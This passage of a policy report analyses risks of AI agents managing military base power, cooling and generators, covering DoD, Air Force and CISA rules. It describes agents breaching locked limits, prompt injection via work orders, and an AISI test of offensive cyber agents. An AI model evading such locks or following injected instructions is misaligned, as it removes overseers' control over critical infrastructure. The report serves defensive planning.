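AISI attaches substantial caveats to the result. The safeguards were off, no human defenders were present, and an error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also warns that a small network with no cloud services is unusual today, but DoD wants base control networks to be small and self-contained, which makes the result more relevant to them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Base control networks are probably less well maintained than the simulated one, and few bases have a capable security team monitoring their pumps.

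A base that follows DoD's rules couldn't use Astra unless OpenAI let it run the model on its own hardware. It would more likely install an open-weight model, which anyone can download. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, open-weight models with Astra's cyber ability could be available between January and April 2027. By then, a firewall or a restricted account would be a weaker barrier between an agent and a critical controller than it was when DoD wrote its criteria, but a data diode or a single wired contact would be as strong as before.

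## How an AI agent could help or harm a mission: a worked failure analysis

There is no public case of an AI agent interrupting a mission through a base's utilities, so this example uses an invented base. It has a total load of 12 megawatts (MW), of which 4 MW is critical, and a central plant with three 2 MW diesel generators. A 5 megawatt-hour (MWh) battery runs alongside the grid and, if the grid fails, immediately takes over until the generators are ready. The buildings have no generators or batteries of their own.

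### A battery emptied to save money

A supervisory agent manages the battery and has been instructed to cut peak charges, the part of an electricity bill that depends on the customer's highest demand. This instruction is plausible because Marqusee, Becker and Ericson, in *Resilience and economics of microgrids*, count bill savings and payments for reducing demand among the important economic benefits of combining batteries with generators and solar panels. On a hot afternoon, the agent discharges the battery from full to 20% to reduce the bill, and then the grid fails.

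At 20% the battery holds 1 MWh. Its controller stops discharging at 10% to protect the cells, so only 0.5 MWh is usable. If the base disconnects everything except the critical buildings, the battery lasts

0.5 MWh ÷ 4 MW = 0.125 hours, or 7.5 minutes

If nobody disconnects anything, the battery has to supply 12 MW and lasts 2.5 minutes. With a fixed reserve of 40%, it would have had 1.5 MWh to use, enough to run the critical buildings for 22.5 minutes. These times assume the battery's electronics can deliver the full load, but many batteries of this size couldn't supply 12 MW and would shut down at once.

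Disconnecting the other 8 MW quickly is therefore almost as important as the reserve. Running everything for one minute uses as much energy as running the critical load for three, so a one-minute delay cuts the 7.5 minutes to 5.5. The Whole Building Design Guide's specification for microgrid controls puts load shedding in the slower control layer. A load-shedding relay, which opens breakers based on its own local measurement, would be faster. It should respond to the loss of the grid connection rather than to a drop in frequency, because the battery may hold the frequency steady until it is nearly empty.

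The 40% reserve leaves the agent 3 MWh to work with instead of 4, so over a two-hour peak the agent can cut demand by 1.5 MW instead of 2 MW. At an illustrative price of $15 per kilowatt per month, the base gives up $7,500 a month in savings for an extra 15 minutes of critical power.

### When the missing charge matters

The reserve matters only if some of the generators don't start.

| Generators that start | Critical load left uncovered | Battery at 20% lasts | Battery at 40% lasts |
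|---|---|---|---|
| Three | None, with 2 MW to spare | Not needed | Not needed |
| Two | None, with nothing to spare | Not needed | Not needed |
| One | 2 MW | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| None | 4 MW | 7.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes |

If all three generators start within a minute, the battery supplies less than 0.1 MWh and the agent's decision does no harm. The generators can then use their spare 2 MW to recharge the battery. If only two start, they can carry the critical load but can't recharge the battery, so in a later failure it would have no more charge than the agent left in it.

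Two generators rarely fail by coincidence. Even at the start-failure rate of the poorly maintained Hong Kong generators, it would happen in about one blackout in 1,200. A shared cause, such as a fuel valve left shut after maintenance, is more likely to stop both. Suppose that happens, and the technician on duty needs 15 minutes to drive to the plant and five minutes to open the valve and start the engines. The critical buildings never lose power if the battery is at 40%, but at 20% they are dark for 12.5 minutes, and the servers inside may take much longer to restart.

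The larger reserve makes no difference if a technician is already at the plant and can open the valve in five minutes. It also can't cover a serious breakdown. Marqusee and colleagues put the average repair time for a failed generator at 37 hours, including the time to get parts and people to the site. Any battery on this base would run out long before then, and the extra 15 minutes would at most let staff save their work and hand the mission to another site. With all three generators stopped, the larger reserve prevents a blackout only if the fault takes between 7.5 and 22.5 minutes to fix. That range is narrow, but it probably includes many of the simple faults a technician can fix on arrival.

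The agent also drains the battery when blackouts are more likely. Peak charges arise when demand is high, often in hot weather, which also strains the grid. If the battery is below 40% for two hours a day, it is low about 8% of the time. But if a third of blackouts happen during those hours, it will be low in a third of them.

### Analyzing a failure in which nothing broke

The agent followed its instructions and the battery worked as designed, so a search for broken parts alone would miss this failure. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis on DoD's risk methods, explains that System-Theoretic Process Analysis identifies unsafe control actions and the losses that follow from them. An analyst takes each command and asks what would happen if it never came, came when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or lasted too long. On the invented base, the discharge lasted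 too long. The same questions reveal other problems, such as failing to recharge before a storm, or recharging during an outage when the generators have no spare capacity.

The thesis also proposes judging risk by how effective the safeguards are, instead of by an estimated probability. This suits AI agents, since nobody has a failure rate for one running a base. Slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, describe a similar convention for fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. Engineers set the probability of software failure to 1 unless they have analysis to justify a lower figure. For an agent, this means assuming that it will take the harmful action and asking what would stop it.

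### Errors and incomplete instructions

An agent can harm a mission through a simple error, without an attacker or a conflict of goals. Suppose two generators are carrying the 4 MW critical load with the battery empty, and the agent misreads a meter and reconnects 1 MW of housing. The generators slow down and the frequency falls. A load-shedding relay detects the drop and disconnects the housing almost immediately, whatever the agent is doing. But a relay usually disconnects a whole power line, not a single building. If a command post had moved into a building on the housing line and nobody had updated the relay plan, the relay would protect the generators but cut power to the command post.

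The battery example shows what happens when an agent's objective omits the mission. The barrier is a fixed set point, here a 40% reserve, stored in the battery's own controller, where the agent can't change it. A sentence in the agent's instructions is much weaker protection, because the agent may misread it or trade it off against savings. A reserve value set on the front end is also weak protection if the agent's account can edit it.

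This barrier does not cover a quantity if nobody has noticed that it protects the mission. An agent told to save fuel might postpone the generators' test runs, which would make the base look more efficient. But NREL found that generators used for other services as well as backup are more reliable because they run more often. Postponing the tests could therefore make the generators less reliable, even though the agent changed no protected setting. Engineers can prevent the agent from changing the test schedule, but only if they recognize beforehand that the schedule matters to the mission.

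### False data and a misused account

A stuck fuel gauge might show 14 days of fuel when five days remain, and an agent that relied on it would advise against ordering a delivery. False instructions can also reach an agent through text it reads, such as a work order or a vendor's manual, which is known as prompt injection. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and allied governments, lists prompt injection among the risks of putting AI into control systems.

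A data diode limits the damage in both cases, because a deceived agent can then only give bad advice. CISA likewise prefers designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI standing access to it. Supervisory and direct control can't use a diode, because they need a path back into the network. A diode also doesn't stop the false fuel reading, so someone has to measure the tank by hand. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when the two disagree.

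Someone who takes over the agent's account gets all of the agent's permissions. CISA advises logging the AI under its own identity, but that doesn't keep a water pump running. A technician on site can keep it running by turning a manual switch to "hand", provided the switch acts directly on the motor. At an Army Reserve center with no full-time staff, the nearest technician may be hours away. Some equipment has no useful manual position. A switch can't recharge an empty battery, for example, so the battery needs a limit that takes effect before it is drained.

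### Exceeding its authority, and repeating a fault on many bases

An agent that is locked out of a reserve might look for a way around the lock, as agents in tests and on real systems have done with other obstacles. If it reached the engineering tools, it could leave the microgrid controller unable to respond properly to a blackout. The barrier against this is local start, in which a generator detects the loss of voltage itself and starts even if the microgrid controller is not working.

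The invented base may not have this protection, because its central plant may rely on the microgrid controller for the start command. The designers would have to give each engine its own voltage sensor and starting logic, and block the agent's access to both. Because one engine can carry only half the critical load, they would also have to block the agent's access to the fast controllers that synchronize the generators.

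Faults that repeat across sites defeat backups that would otherwise work. Suppose a mission can move from its main base to a second one, and each has a 1% chance of losing power through an agent's mistake during a crisis. The chance of losing both is one in 10,000 if the mistakes are independent, but one in 100 if both bases use the same agent with the same flaw and the same conditions trigger it at both. CISA warns more generally that AI can link actions more tightly and raise the risk of cascading failure.

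The best barrier is a backup that is controlled differently. DoD suggests connecting a critical building's main cooling unit to the base-wide system while leaving the second unit on purely local controls. This also works between bases if the backup site runs without the agent or receives each new version of the model several weeks after the main site. The barrier is missing when one central system adjusts hundreds of buildings.

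Delaying updates wouldn't help if the problem the agents share is their objective. During a heat wave, agents with the same instruction on ten bases could drain all ten batteries to 20% on the same afternoon, and a regional blackout could follow that evening. Only a fixed reserve on each base would prevent the batteries from being drained this far.

### What the base would gain

The same agent could also prevent failures. The well-maintained generators that Marqusee and colleagues studied started about 27 times a year, or roughly every two weeks. A fault that develops between starts may therefore stay hidden for a week on average, and the repair takes another day and a half. An agent that noticed the fault within a day would cut the generator's downtime from about 8.5 days to 2.5. On the invented base, a second failure during those extra six days would leave the critical load short of power.

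A simple voltage alarm would catch a dying starter battery as well as an agent would. An agent would help more with faults that have no single warning sign, such as an engine that runs slightly hotter and burns slightly more fuel each month. DoD notes that mechanical faults, which this kind of monitoring addresses, are the most likely cause of failure in diesel backup power. In a fictional example from CISA, the goals for an AI system are to warn of a generator failure 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%.

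An agent could also notice when a system has lost its spare capacity. When several machines share a load and one stops, the others pick up its share without interruption, so nobody in the building notices. DoD requires designers to make sure operators are told about the failure. On a base with frequent alarms, an agent might help by putting that alarm at the top of the list and explaining that the next failure will stop the mission.

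During a blackout, an agent would help mainly by speeding up diagnosis. Suppose the technician driving to the plant doesn't know that the fuel valve is shut and needs ten minutes to find out. Power returns after 30 minutes, too late to keep the critical buildings on even with a 40% battery reserve. If an agent identifies the valve while the technician is driving, by comparing the fuel pressure on all three engines, power returns after 20 minutes and the 40% reserve keeps the buildings on. But if an agent managing the battery has left it at 20%, they go dark even with the faster diagnosis. The agent also needs power and a working network during the blackout to make the diagnosis.

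Covering for absent staff is the least certain gain. An agent can watch the screens at 3 a.m. and decide whom to wake, but it can't open a valve by hand. DoD already tells designers not to rely on an operator to start any backup unit, because the operator may be absent or make a mistake, so ordinary automation should handle this most urgent job. An agent would be more useful in a long outage, when it could advise a tired shift on slower decisions, such as which buildings to disconnect so that the fuel lasts another two days.

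### Loss of manual skill

People get worse at tasks they stop doing. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but gives no measurements.

Suppose a shop's six technicians diagnose a cooling plant fault 24 times a year, or about four times each. If an agent takes over nine-tenths of the diagnoses, each technician does one roughly every two and a half years, so a technician on a three-year assignment might do only one. The cases left to the technicians would also tend to be the hardest, which the agent couldn't solve. An agent that only advises can cause this loss of practice as easily as one with more authority, because diagnosis is the work it takes over.

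Automation already does much of the routine work on bases, and automatic controllers have run cooling loops alone for decades. Technicians at short-staffed bases may not be practicing these skills even without an agent, so a new technician might learn more from an agent that explained its diagnoses than in a shop with no one to teach them. CISA asks for such explanations and argues that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training.

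A base can measure the loss by timing its crew with the agent switched off. The result should also determine the size of the battery reserve. If *T* is the number of minutes that the crew needs to restore power, the reserve on the invented base has to be at least

10% + (4 MW × *T*/60) ÷ 5 MWh

For a crew that needs 20 minutes, this comes to about 37%, so a 40% reserve is enough. If the crew loses practice and needs 30 minutes, the reserve has to rise to 50%. A base that never repeated the test would keep the 40% reserve and believe it was still enough.

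### Authority against consequence

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, offers a way to connect an agent's authority to the harm it could do. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for defense acquisition staff, says the standard covers infrastructure and requires an assessment of hazards from AI. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, describes the standard's five categories of software control. In the most dangerous category, software acts with no possibility of planned detection and intervention before an accident. In the second, there is time for independent safety mechanisms to work. The other three, in decreasing order of danger, are software whose commands another party must complete, software that only informs decisions, and software with no effect on safety.

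By these definitions, an agent's category depends on both its job and the barriers around it. The battery agent falls into the most dangerous category if nothing else protects the reserve, and probably into the next one down if the battery's controller enforces the reserve. An advisory agent usually counts as software that only informs decisions. But if staff must act immediately on its warning to prevent an accident, the standard places it in the second most dangerous category, alongside software that operates equipment. If a base removed its ordinary alarms because the agent's were better, the agent would move into a more dangerous category without gaining any new permission. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) notes that software with more autonomy over hazardous functions takes more effort to assure.

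The standard's severity grades are poorly suited to rating harm to missions. Another set of NDIA slides defines the lowest grade as injuries that cause no lost workdays and losses under $100,000. A 12.5-minute power outage at a command post might injure nobody and damage nothing, so it could count as negligible even if analysts missed a missile launch.

The grades in the columns below are therefore based on the consequence for the mission. They are judgments drawn from the invented base, not DoD rules. They are stricter about direct control partly because CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such control systems.

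| Agent's authority | Only comfort or cost is at risk | A spare or reserve is at risk | The mission could stop within minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Acceptable with ordinary review | Acceptable if staff confirm key readings by other means | Acceptable through a data diode, if separate alarms remain in place |
| Supervisory | Acceptable within limits that the controllers enforce | Acceptable only if the reserve is locked outside the agent's reach | Not acceptable; critical set points should stay fixed |
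| Direct | Suitable for a trial, with manual switches and staff on site | Not acceptable without independent local start and load-shedding relays | Not acceptable |

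## Whether these systems are weakly guarded: the argument and its objections

Anyone who claims that base control systems are weakly guarded against the risks of AI agents has to defend something like this argument:

1. Missions depend on these systems more than the systems' security ratings suggest.
2. Bases apply the written protections incompletely.
3. DoD spreads responsibility, skill and money thinly over its bases.
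4. DoD's oversight of AI concentrates on weapons and information networks.
5. Bases will give agents authority over equipment early, because the work looks routine.

Therefore, an agent could gain the power to stop a mission before anyone is in a position to stop the agent.

Guarding a base's control systems means both keeping intruders out and supervising any agent the base has let in on purpose. Ratings, written protections and staffing affect both tasks. The state of AI oversight and the speed of adoption matter mostly for supervising the agent.

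### Ratings and the missions behind them

DoD rates a control system by the effects of losing it, so in principle the rating always reflects the importance of the mission it supports. A system ends up underrated when nobody has noticed that a mission depends on it.

Dependencies are easy to miss. If a mission relies on 12 pieces of equipment and the people mapping it have a 95% chance of finding each one, their chance of finding all 12 is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The 95% is only an illustration, and real misses probably cluster in equipment that another organization owns, as the drain pipe at Red Hill suggests.

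The Air Force has a database for recording these links, but the Department of the Air Force only tells Sixteenth Air Force, its cyber defense organization, to "encourage" civil engineers to record the control system hardware and software behind task critical assets. If nobody records that a mission depends on a chiller, an official deciding what an agent may do to that chiller has little reason to hesitate.

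The premise is plausible for shared equipment and for equipment with a different owner, but nobody has shown that it holds in general. The Air Force's default rating for a mission-critical system is Moderate in all three parts, which is not careless, and a tested manual fallback is a legitimate reason for a lower rating. Outsiders also can't compare ratings with missions, because DoD doesn't publish a list of either.

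### Protections that depend on each base

The audits leave little doubt that bases apply written protections incompletely. They don't show whether the gaps would matter for an agent, and some would matter more than others. An outdated operating system, for example, makes it easier for an intruder to get in but does little to worsen an authorized agent's decisions.

Gaps in monitoring matter for both. A Sixteenth Air Force squadron provides cybersecurity services for control systems on the civil engineers' own network. For the remaining systems, the Department of the Air Force was still deciding in August 2026 who would watch for attacks. Security staff on each base must also review control system logs, but the rule sets no interval, and a local commander can generally waive the requirement. The reviewers are supposed to look for unauthorized attempts and signs of compromise, which do not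 include a poor set point from an agent with a valid account.

Testing is another weakness. A base must test a configuration change before putting it into use, but the Air Force doesn't expect bases to buy separate test systems for software updates. An agent's first test on a real valve could therefore involve equipment that a mission is using. The manual override requirement has no completion date.

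The Air Force memorandum divides responsibility among an authorizing official, that official's representative, security assessors, a system owner, a security manager, a security officer, the engineering center and the base's communications squadron. To build skill in these jobs, the service requires base civil engineers to take a course in control system cybersecurity and experienced technicians in several trades to take a five-day hands-on course. None of the three courses in the memorandum has AI in its title.

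Having each base run its own systems also makes a shared fault less likely, an advantage the argument leaves out. A well-funded central office could fix more vulnerabilities, but it could also install the same flawed agent at every base in a month. The premise is right about money and staff, but central control wouldn't be a simple remedy.

### AI rules for weapons, code and text

The best-known US rule on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely, so it doesn't apply to a chiller. DoD first issued it in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest update to January 2023.

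The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to have become public by October.

A revised directive would probably still leave out base utilities, because the debate about revising it is about weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* asks for tighter definitions of the existing terms. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the current directive sets no specific testing protocols for AI.

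The Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* covers the electrical distribution system that powers a weapon but not the weapon's internal targeting or firing systems. An agent running that electrical system could leave the weapon without power, yet Directive 3000.09 would not apply to the agent.

In a 2021 memo, DoD also set out six general tenets for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. They aren't binding, and DoD doesn't follow them closely even for weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 of DoD's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled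 three of its ten positions, or about one person for every hundred projects, and an energy manager's agent would have to compete with targeting software for their attention. The premise therefore overstates how closely DoD watches AI in weapons.

The most concrete new rule concerns AI that writes software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026 a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical or security-critical functions. The rule would arguably apply if an agent rewrote the sequence in which a plant's pumps start. It wouldn't apply if the agent raised the plant's water temperature by 5°C, because no code would change, even though the higher temperature might do more harm.

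The same instruction bars staff from giving non-public schematics or configuration scripts to generative AI that isn't on DoD's own systems. That would keep many outside AI services from advising on a base's equipment, because they would need those documents.

DoD's newest contract terms cover what a model writes, requiring language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. Truthfulness includes acknowledging uncertainty, which would help when an advisory agent has a doubtful fuel reading. But a contractor has 15 business days to answer a complaint about an output, which is too slow for an overheating server room that may fail within minutes.

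Broader rules are coming. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI systems. Such a policy mainly protects a model from tampering and theft, and wouldn't determine how much a model that hasn't been tampered with may adjust a boiler. The White House also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, and a joint risk management strategy and standard test methods within 120 days. It wants AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct what a system does. Control systems that are critical to military missions count as national security systems, so the governance policy should cover them.

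NSPM-11 also directs agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If DoD wrote that requirement into a base's contract, the vendor couldn't quietly replace the model that runs the cooling.

The rules for the base's other systems probably come from the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, which applies outside national security systems. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes how the Department of Homeland Security has applied it. The department requires human oversight when an AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect health and safety or critical infrastructure. Under a similar test at DoD, even an advisory agent could need formal oversight if technicians usually followed its recommendations. Homeland Security also lets its chief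 AI officer waive any requirement in its policy if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide rules.

### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

The most relevant document is the December 2025 guidance from CISA, the National Security Agency and allied governments. It advises owners and operators of critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI, decide whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and make sure people can oversee the system. Its warning against letting language models make safety decisions is the clearest official position on the subject.

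How much that position rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision. Overriding a boiler's pressure limit is clearly one, but letting a server room that supports missile warning warm by three degrees may not be, because nobody would be hurt. A base that followed the guidance literally could keep its agent away from everything that might injure a person and still let it interrupt a mission.

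The guidance doesn't bind a base commander. But the National Security Agency is part of DoD, so an official who let a language model control a critical load would be going against published advice from within the department. That may restrain officials more effectively than some of the formal rules do.

No public DoD rule directly addresses an AI agent that operates a building or utility, so the premise about oversight is partly right. But an agent would still be subject to other rules.

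### Who would approve an agent

On an Air Force base, the rules for control systems already determine whose approval an agent would need. The middle column of the table comes from the Department of the Air Force memorandum. The right-hand column is inference, because the memorandum has no rule on AI.

| Who | What the rules ask them to check | What they would also need to know about an agent |
|---|---|---|
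| System owner on the base | Contract terms, such as open protocols and government-owned maintenance computers | Whether the vendor can change the model without telling the base |
| Air Force engineering center | Designs and proposals for new controls at Level 2 or above | What the agent does when a sensor is wrong |
| Configuration control board | Design changes to an accredited system | The full range of actions it is approving |
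| Authorizing official | Whether the remaining cyber risk is acceptable, given mission needs | The worst thing the agent's permissions would allow |
| DoD's chief information officer | Any request for a waiver to use a commercial internet connection | Whether the base can run without the agent |

The authorizing official, appointed by the Air Force's information security leadership, makes the final decision. This person may never have seen the plant and will decide largely from documents. Those documents describe accounts, software versions and open vulnerabilities well, but they were not designed to show how a system makes choices.

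To judge an agent, the official would need evidence that the memorandum doesn't require. The most useful would be a list of every command the agent's account can send and a demonstration that the controllers reject values outside their limits. The official should also see how the agent behaved in simulation when it couldn't complete its task within its permissions, since agents in other settings have broken rules in that situation. The base would have to name the person who reads the agent's logs and can switch the agent off at any hour. A timed drill without the agent would show whether the crew can still do the work.

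Engineers must consult mission owners or mission assurance staff when they identify critical systems, but the memorandum doesn't require the mission's commander, the tenant in the command building, to agree before the authorizing official accepts a risk to the building's cooling. The base commander gets an annual briefing on unfixed vulnerabilities, but it would include an agent only if someone had recorded the agent as a shortfall. Requiring the tenant's signature would add little work and would involve the person who would lose the most if the cooling failed.

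The Air Force allows zero trust pilot equipment on an authorized control system only after the authorizing official approves it under the rules for temporary test permits. It could require the same approval for trials of AI agents without writing a new policy.

### Whether agents will arrive early

The claim that agents will get authority early is a forecast, and it has the weakest evidence of the five. According to KJZZ, DoD promised an "AI-first" force across all components in a January 2026 memo, and those components include civil engineers. The White House wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Bases are short of technicians, and an agent that adjusts thermostats sounds much less alarming than one that picks targets.

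So far, though, DoD has used language models mostly to handle information. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports agreements in May 2026 with eight companies to put AI on classified networks, and an October order for AI tools that help officials classify documents. These uses need no new wiring, but an agent that controls buildings needs digital controls, which most Army buildings lack. It must also go through a slow authorization process, which gives officials time to object.

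For most buildings, then, the forecast will probably be wrong for years. It is more worrying for the minority that already have digital controls and a shared front end, because a base could extend an agent's authority there in small steps. At first, a technician might approve each of the agent's recommendations. After six months of approving nearly all of them, the shop might let the agent carry out minor ones without approval, and later count more of them as minor. If the base treats each step as ordinary operation rather than a design change, the configuration board may never review their combined effect.

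The AI developer may not be much of a check on this either. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a DoD policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. DoD's public dispute with Anthropic over that policy was about fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but the wording would presumably also cover running a substation. A developer that thought its model unsuited to that job could warn the base but might be unable to forbid the use.

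### What local control and isolation achieve

The best objection to the whole argument is that cooling loops and generators are meant to work without a network. This answers the most alarming version of the claim, that one failure at the front end could cut power to a base. It is a much weaker answer to the risk of a valid but harmful command, such as one that empties a battery.

DoD's criteria also exclude most agents that run on a vendor's cloud. The Department of the Air Force can withdraw a system's permission to operate if someone makes an unauthorized internet connection. This is a strong barrier, but it has openings:

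- The authorizing official and DoD's chief information officer can together allow a commercial connection.
- The base civil engineer can allow remote maintenance as a last resort, for a limited time and with written approval.
- The Air Force has set encryption requirements for zero trust pilots that use commercial cellular or satellite links between a cloud and control system devices, so it evidently expects some pilots to do so.

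Officials may have good reasons for each exception. But AI companies are also moving their models onto military networks, so "cloud-hosted" will less often mean "outside the military."

The Department of War's zero trust guidance for operational technology partly answers the complaint that DoD neglects these systems. It covers facility controls, power grids and water treatment, and it includes isolated systems because the department thinks isolation creates "a false sense of security". But system owners may remove requirements that don't fit their equipment if they document why. The guidance also doesn't cover defense critical infrastructure, for which DoD plans separate guidance. Until that appears, equipment inside the most important facilities could have less specific direction than equipment outside them. The Air Force notes that DoD's zero trust strategy sets no target date for operational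 technology, while ordinary information systems have until the end of fiscal year 2027.

Another objection is that civilian utilities may be weaker still. The limited public record supports this. Intruders have disrupted small water and energy utilities, but there is no published case of one shutting off a base's power or water, and most civilian plants don't have armed guards. No one has audited bases and utilities by the same standard, so the size of the difference is unknown. If civilian utilities are weaker, a planner with a small budget might do more for a mission by helping the local water company than by hardening the base.

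But a base has generators, fuel pumps and stored water for when the civilian utility fails. The less reliable the utility, the more often the base will depend on its own controls, and the more harm an agent's mistake with those controls would do. The objection is a good reason to spend money outside the base, but the equipment inside is no less important.

### An intruder and an authorized agent

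Much of what DoD requires protects well against one of these dangers and poorly against the other.

| Protection | Against an intruder | Against an authorized agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on commercial internet connections | Closes the easiest way in | Excludes agents that a vendor hosts, but has no effect on one installed on the base |
| Software updates | Close known vulnerabilities | Almost no effect |
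| Separate accounts with few permissions | Limit where a stolen account can go | Limit what the agent can reach, but not how well it decides |
| Log review | Can reveal a break-in | Works only if the reviewer understands the equipment |
| Limits stored in the controllers | Reduce the damage, unless the intruder can change them | Block any command outside the limits |
| Manual switches | Let staff restore service | Let staff restore service |

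The claim that bases are weakly protected against intruders is fairly well documented, though much of the evidence is old and auditors have withheld the numbers. The Air Force does have written rules against most of the weaknesses the auditors found, so the remaining problems are mainly money, staff and follow-through.

The claim that bases would supervise an authorized agent poorly has less direct evidence, because no such agents exist to audit. It rests on the absence of any public DoD rule on who watches an agent's set points, how often, or what the agent must have demonstrated first. This gap would be easier to fix than thousands of old controllers, since a few pages of requirements would cover most of it and no base would have to undo an existing installation.

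An agent's account is more valuable to an intruder if it has wide permissions, so a base with poor security has more reason to keep its agent's authority narrow. Even a base with excellent security could fail a mission because nobody was checking its agent. Where money is short, limits in the controllers are the best purchase, because they restrict what any command can do, whether it comes from an intruder, a mistaken agent or a technician who mistypes a number.
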